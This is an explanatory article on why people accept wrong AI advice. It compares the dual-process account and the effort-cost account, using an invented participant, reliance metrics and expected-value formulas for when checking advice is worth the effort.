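# Why people accept wrong AI advice: unchecked intuition or the cost of checking

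## What is overreliance on AI advice, and what are the two explanations?

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's advice when that advice is wrong. A doctor who follows a mistaken AI diagnosis overrelies, and so does a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) mentions a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that a language model had made up. Researchers in human-computer interaction and psychology study the problem mostly through short decision tasks, where they know the right answer to every question. They disagree about why people accept wrong advice. Some hold that people accept it through quick, intuitive thinking and never examine it with slower, analytical thinking. Others hold that people weigh the effort of checking against the likely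 benefit and often decide not to check.

The tasks share a form that Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call AI-advised decision making. An AI system gives *advice* by recommending an answer to a question, sometimes with an *explanation*, and a person then makes the *final decision*. The explanation is whatever the AI shows to support its answer, such as a highlighted path, a written argument or a list of features. The set-up comes from older research on advice between people, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides.

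*Overreliance* means accepting wrong advice, and *underreliance* means rejecting right advice. *Appropriate reliance* usually means accepting advice when it is right and correcting it when it is wrong. These terms describe what people do, which is separate from how much they trust the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, so someone with little faith in an AI may still take its answer at the end of a long shift.

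### Counting accepted errors

The standard measure of overreliance is the percentage of an AI's wrong predictions that a person accepts. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) use this definition in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports a set of maze-solving experiments.

Rosa, an invented participant, answers 30 multiple-choice questions with four options each. An AI system suggests an answer to each question, with a short explanation. It is right on 24 questions and wrong on 6. Rosa accepts four of the six wrong suggestions, so her overreliance is 4/6, or 67%. She also rejects three of the 24 right ones, so her underreliance is 3/24, or 12.5%. Both figures are needed to judge how well she uses the AI, because someone who rejected every suggestion would have zero overreliance but would still be using the AI badly.

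Part of the 67% could be coincidence. A person who ignored the AI and guessed among four options would pick its wrong suggestion 25% of the time, which is one or two questions out of six. With only two options, they would pick it 50% of the time. Also, when the AI is wrong on a two-option question, there is only one wrong answer to choose, so every mistake looks like agreement with the AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes with four exits partly for this reason.

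Rosa might also have made some of these errors without any help. Suppose it were known what she would have answered alone:

| The AI's suggestion | Rosa's own answer | Questions | Suggestions she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The same | 15 | 15 |
| Right | Different, so wrong | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong, a different option | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong, the same option | 1 | 1 |

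In two of the four cases where she accepted wrong advice, she gave up a right answer. In another she swapped one wrong option for another, and in the last the AI repeated her own mistake. The 67% covers all four. *Overreliance* in the everyday sense is narrower. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes people following wrong suggestions when they "would have made a better choice on their own", and *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) likewise classifies advice by whether it is better or worse than the answer the person would have reached alone.

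An experimenter cannot look up Rosa's private answers, so studies need a substitute, such as a group that works without AI. Buçinca and colleagues had other participants answer the same questions unaided. Where the AI was wrong, they also sorted the aided answers into correct answers, answers that matched the AI's, and other errors. If people like Rosa picked the AI's wrong option 17% of the time when working alone, the advice would account for about 50 of her 67 percentage points. This comparison holds only on average, so it cannot identify which of Rosa's four errors came from the AI.

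The other substitute is to ask for an answer first, then show the advice and let the person revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measure appropriate reliance and found this procedure in 20. The procedure allows a stricter count of overreliance, such as the one in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which includes only cases where a person gives up a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one. That paper draws no conclusion about reliance when the first answer and the advice agree. By its count, Rosa overrelied twice.

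Ten of the 22 studies use the plain count and ten use measures built on first answers. The second group usually reports how often people keep a right first answer against wrong advice (Rosa does so on two of four occasions) and how often they drop a wrong first answer for right advice (six of nine). Rates from the two kinds of study are therefore hard to compare. The two-step procedure may also change the behaviour it is used to measure, because making people commit to an answer before they see the advice is itself a *cognitive forcing function*, an interface step meant to make them think at the moment of decision.

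### Scripted advice

A real model won't produce exactly six wrong suggestions in 30 on request, so many experimenters write the advice themselves and present it as coming from an AI, a method known as *simulated AI*. Raees and Papangelis found it in seven of the 22 studies they reviewed, and both of the experiments that did most to define the two explanations use it.

Buçinca and colleagues showed participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. They simulated the AI instead of training a model so that they could control the type and prevalence of its errors. The simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. In every other case, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second-most carbohydrates.

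Vasconcelos and colleagues had a further reason to make the AI about as accurate as the participants. It makes sense for people to always follow an AI they know is much better than they are, and to ignore one they know is much worse. In pilot tests, participants solved 83.5% of the mazes alone, so the experimenters set the AI's accuracy at 80%. They also spread its errors about evenly across mazes with short, medium and long solutions, so that participants wouldn't learn to distrust its advice on one type of maze.

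The controls in these experiments make them less realistic, including in ways that affect why people fail to check. In the maze experiments, whenever the AI was wrong, its explanation traced a path through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could be certain of the error. Fok and Weld think explanations rarely expose errors so clearly in practice, since an AI can make a bad recommendation for a credible-looking reason. The error rate is also artificial. One wrong suggestion in four or five gives experimenters enough errors to study, but a sensible person would consider how often the AI is wrong before deciding whether to check. People's behaviour with an AI that is 80% accurate may therefore not predict their behaviour with one that is 99.9% accurate.

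In 20 of the 22 reviewed studies, the participants were novices, mostly laypeople or online crowd workers, who had little at stake in their answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues concede that few people will ever solve mazes with an AI outside a laboratory. Asking participants to accept or reject a single suggestion also simplifies how people use chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a conversation has no clear moment of decision, and that a user may accept one claim from a partly correct reply and reject another.

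### Two meanings of "too much"

So far, accepting a suggestion has counted as overreliance if the suggestion turned out to be wrong. Fok and Weld call this *outcome-graded* reliance and find two problems with it. First, nobody can apply it until the outcome is known. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to go badly. Second, it can give opposite results for identical choices. Suppose two loan applications have exactly the same features and the AI predicts repayment for both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By this definition, a loan officer who accepted both predictions relied appropriately once and overrelied once, although the officer had no way to tell the cases apart.

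Their alternative is *strategy-graded* reliance, which counts accepting advice as appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person, whatever the outcome. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should take the AI's answer, and doing so is not a mistake even in the rare case when the AI is wrong. Much depends on the information behind the expectation, which might be only the AI's track record. It might also include details of the case at hand, as when a photographer overrides automatic exposure because she knows it is unreliable in snow, or the kind of answer the AI gave, if the person knows that only its positive findings are dependable.

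Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this idea into a measure. They look only at questions where the person's own answer and the AI's differ, since agreement shows nothing about whom the person followed. The reliance level is

γ = Pr(final decision = AI's advice | AI's advice ≠ person's own answer).

The appropriate level of reliance is the γ of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, uses it perfectly and picks whichever of the two answers has the higher expected payoff. A person overrelies if her γ is above that level and underrelies if it is below.

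Rosa's answer differs from the AI's on 14 questions, and she follows the AI on nine of them, so her γ is 64%. Suppose first that nothing in the questions or explanations indicated which suggestions were wrong. On those 14 questions the AI is right nine times and Rosa four times, so the ideal policy is to follow the AI on all of them. Her γ is far below 100%, so she *underrelies*, even though her overreliance is 67% by the standard count.

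Guo and colleagues point to this contradiction in the usual definition. A person who does better with the AI than alone, but worse than the AI by itself, seems to use it too little, yet counting her errors suggests that she mainly accepts its advice too often. Rosa, for example, would get 19 questions right alone and gets 23 right with help, while the AI alone gets 24. Four of her seven errors come from accepting bad advice.

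If every wrong suggestion came with a visible flaw, such as a path through a wall, the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on the nine questions where it is right, keep her own answer on the four where she is right, and finish with 28. (On the remaining question both answers are wrong.) Rosa's rate of nine in 14 would then be exactly right, so by this definition she would not overrely. She would still fall short because she followed the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues call this shortfall *discrimination loss*, as distinct from *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom.

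The same 30 answers count as too much reliance, too little, or the right amount in the wrong cases, depending on the definition and on what Rosa could have seen. Experimenters are often vague about what participants could see. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that researchers cannot call people's decisions worse or biased if they grade them on information they never gave the participants, such as prior probabilities or the scoring rule. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not tell participants the AI's accuracy, but they first gave them practice mazes with feedback, typically ten with two wrong suggestions, so participants had some basis for estimating it.

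### The two explanations

Suppose Rosa has done such a practice round and learned that the AI is right about four times in five. She earns ten cents for each correct answer, and checking a suggestion properly takes her two minutes.

According to the *dual-process account*, Rosa never considered checking the four wrong suggestions she accepted. The name comes from a psychological theory that divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind (System 1) and a slow, effortful, analytical kind (System 2). Buçinca and colleagues propose that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence. Rosa's impression was good, and she took the mere presence of an explanation beside each suggestion as a further sign of competence, so she moved on without asking whether that particular suggestion was right.

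On the *effort-cost account*, Rosa chose not to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a choice between three strategies: do the task alone, verify the AI's answer, or rely on it. Checking could earn her money only when the suggestion was wrong, one time in five, so two minutes of work would bring her about two cents at best. Accepting the suggestions unchecked gave her 21 right answers along with the four errors.

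The 67% figure doesn't favour either explanation, and it could also mean that Rosa checked the advice and missed the flaw. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between doubting an answer, verifying it, and relying on it, which studies often merge. Nearly all the studies they review measure reliance, and few measure the doubt or verification that should come before it.

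The two accounts are more alike than their short summaries suggest. Buçinca and colleagues also say that people avoid analysing explanations because it takes effort, and Vasconcelos and colleagues say that people weigh that effort subconsciously. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether Rosa did anything wrong, which depends on what "too much" means. If it means accepting advice that turned out wrong, all four errors are failures, and both accounts are meant to explain them. If it means accepting a bad bet, the effort-cost account implies that some of the 67% was never excessive. The dual-process account implies that people will also take bad bets, even when checking is easy and a lot depends on it, because they are not weighing anything.

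Intuitive thinking is not always bad, as Buçinca and colleagues note. Rosa's rule of thumb about the AI serves her fairly well, since the AI gets 24 questions right and she gets 19 right alone. A person who does weigh the effort of checking against its benefits can still decide badly, by overrating the AI or underrating her own ability to spot a flaw. Fok and Weld's definition compares the expected performance of the person and the AI but doesn't account for the person's time. Two minutes of checking might improve Rosa's accuracy and still not be worth the time. Rosa spends her own time on checking and suffers the consequences of her own errors, whereas a doctor who skips a check saves her own time while the patient bears most of the risk.

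## How does unchecked intuition lead people to accept wrong advice?

The dual-process account of overreliance comes from a theory of reasoning that psychologists began to develop in the 1970s and 1980s, decades before research on AI advice. Daniel Kahneman popularized it in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), and Güss and Powell (2026) still rank it among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology. It is actually a family of theories that differ on points that matter for advice, such as whether people sense that something is wrong with an intuitive answer before they accept it.

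### Two kinds of thinking

*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) gives an example of each kind of thinking. Even a tired or unmotivated student recognises her maths teacher at the classroom door at once. Finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places takes effort, concentration and a learned procedure, and no answer comes to mind beforehand.

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, define the difference between intuitive and analytical thinking more narrowly than most popular accounts do. They accept that intuitive thinking is typically fast and automatic, and analytical thinking slow and controlled, but these features need not always be present. They define intuitive processes as those that run by themselves when triggered and make little demand on working memory, the limited capacity people use to hold and manipulate information.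 Analytical thinking depends on working memory. It also involves *cognitive decoupling*, or keeping a supposition apart from what one believes. Checking advice requires decoupling because Rosa, with option B already on the screen, has to suppose that B is wrong and work out what would follow.

Stanovich popularised the labels System 1 and System 2 in 1999. He and Evans have since switched to "Type 1" and "Type 2" processing, because the older labels suggest two separate systems in the brain, but researchers who study AI advice still use the older ones.

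Part of the evidence for two kinds of thinking comes from the mistakes people make with logical arguments. In experiments from 1983 that Evans and Stanovich recount, participants judged whether conclusions followed from premises. When the premises were that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap, 71% agreed that some addictive things must therefore not be cigarettes, although the argument is invalid. When an argument of the same form led to the absurd conclusion that some millionaires are not rich, only 10% accepted it. People were judging the conclusion partly by whether they already believed it. Time pressure, or a second task that occupied working memory, strengthened this bias and reduced logical accuracy. Evans and Stanovich argue that if these conditions had only made the task harder, people would have guessed at random instead of relying more on belief.

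Stanovich also divides analytical thinking into capacity and disposition. Capacity is roughly what intelligence tests measure. Disposition is how inclined a person is to use that capacity, for instance by gathering information before making up her mind. Need for Cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, falls under disposition. People with high capacity can fail to use it. In a 2010 study, more able participants resisted the influence of their beliefs only when the instructions specifically told them to reason logically. So a clever person may accept bad advice because nothing prompts her to think about it.

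### The bat and the ball

Theorists disagree about how intuitive and analytical thinking combine. Some think the two run side by side and compete. Kahneman, Evans and Stanovich favour a *default-interventionist* version, in which intuition quickly supplies an answer and that answer stands if analytical thinking doesn't follow.

The best-known illustration is a question from Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people think of 10 cents. Kahneman and Frederick, whom drossbucket's *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018) quotes, suggest that this is because $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and 10 cents is about the right size for the answer. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Writing *b* for the price of the ball gives

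*b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10, so *b* = 0.05.

The test has two more questions of this type. If 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets? The answer is 5 minutes, though 100 comes to mind. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, when did it cover half the lake? The answer is day 47, though 24 comes to mind. Frederick collected answers from 3,428 people, mostly university students. Only 17% got all three questions right, and 33% got none right. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the highest-scoring location, 48% got all three right.

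Frederick had evidence beyond the low scores, which alone don't show that the wrong answer comes to mind first. People who answered 5 cents had often written 10 cents and crossed it out, and he never saw the reverse. Participants also did much better on a similar problem in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same (the bagel costs 12 cents), but the numbers don't suggest an obvious wrong answer. Frederick also asked people to estimate what percentage of others would solve the bat-and-ball problem. Those who had answered 10 cents guessed 92% and those who had answered 5 cents guessed 62%, so the people who got it wrong apparently thought the problem was easier.

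Getting from 10 cents to 5 cents takes two steps. The person must set the intuitive answer aside, which Evans and Stanovich call *override*, and then work out a better one, which they call *replacement*. How right the intuitive answer feels affects the first step. People who are confident in a first answer spend less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence has no relation to accuracy.

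In the bat-and-ball problem, nearly everyone who rejects the wrong answer, 10 cents, finds the right one, 5 cents. But rejecting an AI's suggestion often leaves most of the work to do. Someone who sees that a suggested route through a maze crosses a wall has ruled out one exit and still has to find the right one.

### From intuition to AI advice

Rosa's 30 questions illustrate how Buçinca and colleagues apply the theory to AI advice. After the first few suggestions, she forms an impression that the AI is good at this. Seeing an explanation beside every suggestion strengthens the impression, whether or not she reads it. The impression makes the next suggestion feel right, so she accepts it based on the AI's overall record, without asking whether it is correct for this question.

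Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, said in the 2025 Communications of the ACM article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* that explanations often give users an illusion of understanding, because users tend to process them through System 1. Buçinca and colleagues similarly point out that many designers wrongly assume people will study each explanation and use its content to catch faulty reasoning.

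In their meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found some indirect support for the idea of a general impression. Participants who reported more trust in the AI also followed more of its wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove. But participants rated their trust after answering the questions, so catching the AI's mistakes could have lowered their trust. A good general impression should also lead people to accept more of the right suggestions, but trust did not correlate significantly with accepting those.

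Advice may also influence people more directly through *anchoring*, the tendency for a value seen first to pull later judgements towards it. If Rosa sees B before she has thought about the question, she may look for reasons why B is right and never seriously consider C. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they decided alone before seeing the AI's recommendation. Anchoring doesn't require any opinion about the AI, so it should affect even first-time users, and it should weaken if they commit to an answer beforehand. A general impression that the AI is competent requires some experience with the system, or at least knowledge of its reputation, and it could lead Rosa to drop an answer she had already given.

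Both ideas have a precursor in research on automated equipment. In the 1990s, psychologists studying how pilots use cockpit automation coined the term *automation bias* for the habit of following an automated cue as a shortcut, without looking for other information. They distinguished *errors of commission*, in which an operator follows a wrong instruction, from *errors of omission*, in which an operator misses a problem because the system gave no alert. What studies of AI advice usually count as overreliance corresponds to errors of commission. The older work dealt mainly with instruments and alarms, so it had little to do with systems that give reasons for their answers, as many AI systems now do.

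### Three ways checking can fail

The claim that people "did not engage System 2" can mean several things. Evans and Stanovich cite brain-imaging studies of reasoning in which activity in one region accompanied a conflict between logic and belief, while activity in another accompanied a successful override of belief. Noticing a problem, acting on it and solving it are thus separate events. When Rosa accepts a wrong suggestion, she might have noticed nothing wrong, felt a doubt and let it go, or examined the suggestion carefully and still concluded that it was right.

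The three failures would look different in an experiment and would call for different remedies:

| What happens | What an experimenter should see | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa notices no conflict | She accepts wrong suggestions as quickly and confidently as right ones | Anything that exposes the conflict, such as having her answer first |
| She notices a conflict but doesn't pursue it | She is slower or less sure on wrong suggestions, but accepts them anyway, especially if she dislikes effortful thinking | Higher stakes or easier checking |
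| She analyses the suggestion and gets it wrong | She takes a long time, and her ability matters more than her motivation | Training, more time, or an explanation that makes the error easier to see |

People who describe overreliance as unchecked intuition usually mean that the person notices no conflict. This version differs most from the effort-cost account, since Rosa can hardly decide that a doubt isn't worth pursuing if she never has one. Dropping a doubt is much closer to a decision about effort. Buçinca and colleagues mention effort as well as shortcuts, so their argument allows for both. Failed analysis fits neither account well, because in that case Rosa did think about the question, and making her think more might not help.

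The effect of rewards separates the two explanations less clearly than the table suggests. Someone who doesn't notice anything wrong has no particular reason to check one suggestion over another, but a larger reward might make her more watchful throughout. Evans and Stanovich list motivation, along with difficulty and novelty, among the things that prompt analytical thinking, and they say that people want to block intuitive shortcuts when a decision matters. If people check more when more money is at stake, that would therefore count against the idea that they accept advice regardless of its importance, but it wouldn't refute dual-process theory as Evans and Stanovich state it.

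An accepted wrong suggestion looks the same in the data whichever of the three failures produced it. Separating answers that repeat the AI's mistake from other wrong answers helps a little. When the AI was wrong, 64% of choices about which ingredient to remove matched the AI's among Buçinca and colleagues' participants who saw an explanation straight away, and another 27% were different mistakes. The people who made those different mistakes did not simply take the AI's answer. Some of the 64% may have come from people who thought hard and agreed with the AI for bad reasons.

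Asking people why they accepted the advice may not show whether they checked it either. Evans and Stanovich describe a well-known puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Most choose the cards that the rule mentions, but when asked why, they justify the choice by the logic of the task. Evans and Stanovich know of no case in which anyone gave an established bias of this kind as the reason for a wrong answer. Rosa might likewise sincerely report that she had checked the advice when she had not.

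### Objections to dual-process theory

Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, question whether two-system theories are coherent and whether the evidence supports them. Their main objection, as Evans and Stanovich summarise it, is that the features attributed to each system don't reliably occur together. For example, some fast processes are conscious and some slow ones are not. Evans and Stanovich reply that this would refute only a theory that required every feature to be present. Their own theory requires one type of process to be autonomous and the other to use working memory, and it treats the remaining features as correlates that hold under certain conditions.

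Others argue that a single process could explain the same results. The psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer proposed in 2011 that people apply rules in both intuitive and deliberate judgements. Evans and Stanovich answer that different mental mechanisms could still apply those rules. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their article, argues that their default-interventionist model closely resembles the single-process model they reject.

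In 2018, the psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued that nobody has shown that consciousness, efficiency, intention and control go together, and that the division of thinking into two types should be abandoned. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* quotes a passage in which they apply this argument to the bat-and-ball problem. They say the first answer that comes to mind, 10 cents, is uncontrollable, since no experiment has made people think first of 8 or 13 cents. But it is also intentional, because it occurs only to people trying to solve the problem.

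Five defenders of dual-process theory, including Evans and Stanovich, responded that this criticism attacked an outdated version of the theory, and that a dual-process theory needs only one defining difference between its two types of thinking. Melnikoff and Bargh's (2018) rejoinder, *The Insidious Number Two*, argues that a defining feature with no link to speed, effort, awareness or error can't predict anything. It also quotes several of the defenders' papers, which still describe one type of thinking as fast and automatic and the other as slow and demanding. Evans and Stanovich's earlier article does offer an answer, because it predicts specific correlations, such as one between analytical thinking and intelligence on unfamiliar problems. But by relying on those correlations, the defenders would concede part of Melnikoff and Bargh's argument.

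Much of this criticism doesn't affect the account of AI advice. Buçinca and colleagues need only two claims, that people have a low-effort way of responding to advice and that they often don't move on to a more effortful one. Neither depends on separate brain systems or a fixed bundle of features. But the criticism does undermine some common inferences. Researchers can't conclude from a quick acceptance that Rosa skipped the check without deciding to. She may have decided after the practice round that the AI was reliable enough to accept its advice unchecked, and then done so without further thought. Evans and Stanovich say that people can practise a decision rule until it becomes automatic. If that happened to Rosa, her habit is intuitive now but came from a deliberate judgement, and both explanations of overreliance describe part of what happened.

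The explanation becomes circular if researchers judge whether people used System 2, or analytical thinking, only by whether they rejected bad advice. Researchers need a sign of analytical thinking other than the answer itself, such as the effect of a second task that ties up working memory.

Wim De Neys, one of the five defenders, has since raised an objection that bears more directly on advice. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2022), he criticises the assumption that people can reach some answers only by intuition and others only by deliberation, which he calls *exclusivity*. Some of the evidence against it comes from experiments in which people first answer under severe time pressure and then get time to reconsider. Many of those who end up with the right answer had already given it in their hurried first response. De Neys also asks how people switch from intuition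 to deliberation. If they must deliberate to notice that an intuition is wrong, noticing the error can't be what makes them start deliberating. He proposes that people have several intuitions at once, and that they begin to deliberate when these compete closely enough to make them uncertain.

Critics of De Neys replied that recent dual-process models of reasoning don't rely heavily on exclusivity. Another commentary, *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, questions whether his revised model is simple enough and whether evidence could disprove it.

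If De Neys is right, people may often sense that something is off even when they give the intuitive answer. The imaging evidence Evans and Stanovich cite, which includes a 2008 study by De Neys and others, also suggests that the brain registers such conflicts. This weakens the claim that people accept bad advice because they notice nothing. In more cases, people would then have a doubt but might drop it because pursuing it seems like too much work, as the effort-cost account holds.

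How far this applies to AI advice depends on what the person already knows. In De Neys's tasks, the competing intuition comes from familiar logic or arithmetic. Similarly, someone looking at a photograph of a meal may suspect that the rice contains more carbohydrate than the chicken, and may feel uneasy when the AI says the chicken has more. But someone who has never seen a particular maze has no hunch about its exit, so a wrong path won't make her uneasy until she traces it and finds a wall in the way.

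## When is it rational to accept advice without checking it?

Tracing a suggested path through a maze takes time and concentration, and if the AI is usually right, tracing usually just confirms its answer. If the effort-cost account is right, some of the wrong advice people accept wasn't worth checking. The proportion depends on how burdensome they find the effort and how much they could gain by checking.

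### Thinking as a cost

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed a "law of less work", under which an animal gradually learns to take the less laborious of two courses of action that bring the same reward. Hull meant physical work, but later writers assumed that people economise on thinking too. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson argued that people choose a method of deciding by trading accuracy against effort. Someone looking for a flat could compare every flat on every feature, or take the first one that is cheap enough and close to work. The quick method sometimes misses the best flat, but it can still be the better method when effort is taken into account. Information-systems researchers, among them Peter Todd and Izak Benbasat, applied this idea to computer decision aids. Vasconcelos and colleagues take their guiding principle from research on such aids: people will use a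 strategy more if a tool makes it easier relative to the others.

Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* that researchers often invoked this aversion to mental effort without testing it directly. They let 43 people draw cards from either of two decks, 500 times in all. If the number on a card was blue, participants said whether it was below five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. The colour usually stayed the same from card to card in one deck but usually changed in the other, so people drawing from the second deck had to keep switching between the two questions. Nobody told them about the difference, but they drew from the easier deck 68% of the time, and 36 of the 43 favoured it.

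They weren't trying to finish early, because the experimenters had told them that the session would last an hour at any pace. Nor were they just avoiding mistakes, since fourteen people who made more errors on the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. Twelve others said they hadn't noticed that one deck switched more often, yet they chose the easier one 71% of the time. So Rosa could respond to the effort of checking without thinking about it, which fits the view of Vasconcelos and colleagues that the weighing is subconscious.

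Kool and Botvinick (2014) treat such choices as decisions between mental labour and leisure, in which people weigh the payoff of the work against its inherent cost. Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen's theory of the *expected value of control* also takes into account whether the effort is likely to succeed. "Control" here means deliberately directing one's thinking instead of following habit, and according to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, people use it to get results that their default, habitual processes would not. In *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021) found that participants put in more effort when the reward for success was larger and when their effort had more influence on whether they got it. If Rosa thinks she couldn't spot a wrong path anyway, a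 larger reward gives her little reason to look for one.

People's choices don't show whether thinking feels bad. David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024), in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, pooled 170 studies, with 4,670 participants and 358 tasks, that all used the same workload questionnaire. The tasks that people rated as more mentally effortful were also the ones they found more frustrating. This held with and without feedback and among people with and without a university education, though the pattern was somewhat weaker in studies from Asia. Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, reply that the questionnaire's effort item measures how difficult a task is, not how hard people think. They also doubt that the tasks included thinking that people choose to do, such as playing chess. People differ in how much they enjoy thinking, which is why the Need for Cognition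 questionnaire exists.

Both objections seem fair, but they only slightly weaken the case for advice. Rosa didn't choose her questions for pleasure, and neither did most people who check AI output at work. For someone who does enjoy mazes, checking is less of a burden than the time it takes would suggest, and it could even be a benefit.

### Whether a check pays

Vasconcelos and colleagues apply their three-way choice (rely on the AI, verify its answer or do the task alone) to everyday cases. For instance, people rarely send an automatic reply to an important email from their boss, because a bad reply could hurt them. The researchers use the same reasoning to explain why earlier experiments found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance. An explanation doesn't make verifying more attractive if reading it takes as long as doing the task, as when a question about a short passage comes with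 a written argument of similar length.

They set out this framework in words, but a short formula makes the choice between relying and verifying exact. Let *p* be the probability that the AI's answer is right, and *S* the stakes, meaning the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong final answer. Checking costs *c*, and if the answer is wrong, checking finds and fixes the error with probability *q*. Counting a wrong final answer as zero, the expected payoffs are

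accept without checking: *pS*

check: *pS* + (1 − *p*)*qS* − *c*

so checking pays only if

(1 − *p*) × *q* × *S* > *c*.

The left side is the chance of an error, times the chance that the check repairs it, times the value of the repair.

Participants in the maze experiments earned $4 for 20 minutes, or $12 an hour, which makes a second of their time worth a third of a cent. Suppose that a check repairs 90% of errors. The longest check worth making is then:

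| Stakes | AI's accuracy | Expected gain from checking | Longest worthwhile check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 80% | 9 cents | 27 seconds |
| $0.10 | 80% | 1.8 cents | 5.4 seconds |
| $0.01 | 80% | 0.18 cents | about half a second |
| $0.50 | 99% | 0.45 cents | about 1.4 seconds |

Rosa's questions pay ten cents each and take her two minutes to check. Those two minutes are worth 40 cents, so she should check only if a right answer pays more than $2.22.

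The table also shows that raising the AI's accuracy from 80% to 99% cuts the error rate, and with it the value of checking, by a factor of 20. The usual measure of overreliance can therefore be higher for someone who ends up with fewer wrong answers. A person who checks all 100 suggestions from the 80% AI and corrects 18 of its 20 errors has an overreliance of 10% and two wrong answers, while a person who accepts everything from the 99% AI has an overreliance of 100% and one wrong answer.

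The rule assumes that checking never spoils right advice. In practice a person who goes over a correct answer may talk herself out of it, and Rosa rejected three right suggestions. If a check leads her to abandon a right answer with probability *r*, the condition becomes

[(1 − *p*)*q* − *pr*] × *S* > *c*.

Suppose the checker changes 5% of right answers to wrong ones (*r* = 5%). With the 80% AI and stakes of $0.50, the longest worthwhile check falls from 27 seconds to 21. With the 99% AI, checking would do harm even if it took no time, because the checker would correct nine errors in every thousand answers and introduce about 50. Checking would help only if she spoiled fewer than one right answer in a hundred.

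The probability *q* also combines two steps, finding an error and correcting it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) separates them. In its model, a worker who finds an error has to do the whole task herself, with only her own chance of success. Suppose the stakes are $0.50, she would be right 90% of the time alone, and the work would take two minutes of her time, worth 40 cents. Finding an error is then worth only 45 − 40 = 5 cents to her. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a check that never misses an error would be worth making only if it took three seconds or less. If the work took longer than two and a quarter minutes, she would have no reason to look for errors, because correcting them wouldn't be worth her time. Finding an error would be worth more if she could guess among the remaining answers, as in a maze with four exits.

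Huang and colleagues also assume diminishing returns, so that a glance catches the obvious mistakes and each further minute catches fewer. In one of their formulas, the chance of detecting an error after *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is larger when errors are harder to see. If *T* is 10 seconds, the AI is right 80% of the time, the stakes are $0.50, and errors take no time to correct once found, the best plan is to check every suggestion for 11 seconds. This catches two-thirds of the errors, so even a person who weighed everything correctly would accept a third of the wrong suggestions.

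### Accepting an AI that is less accurate than you are

Relying on the AI also competes with ignoring it and doing the task alone. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, analyse this choice. A right answer earns a reward γ (the letter has nothing to do with the reliance level that Guo and colleagues write the same way), and a wrong one incurs a penalty β. Solving the task oneself costs an effort λ whatever the result. The AI is right with probability P_AI and the person, working alone, with probability P_H. Accepting is at least as good as solving when

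P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β ≥ P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ.

Moving the probabilities to the left gives (P_AI − P_H)(γ + β) ≥ −λ, and hence

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

In the checking rule, *S* is the sum γ + β. Unless the effort is zero, the threshold is below the person's own accuracy, so she should sometimes follow an AI that is less accurate than she is.

Suppose a worker earns 40 cents for a right answer, loses 10 cents for a wrong one and is right 85% of the time alone. Each question takes her 30 seconds, worth 10 cents at $12 an hour. She does better by accepting the AI's answers unchecked if it is right more than 0.85 − 0.10/0.50, or 65%, of the time. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, she earns an average of 25 cents a question by accepting its answers, compared with 22.5 cents by working alone, after subtracting the value of her time. Over 100 questions, accepting the AI's answers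 leads to an average of 15 more mistakes, which cost her $7.50, but saves her 50 minutes, worth $10.

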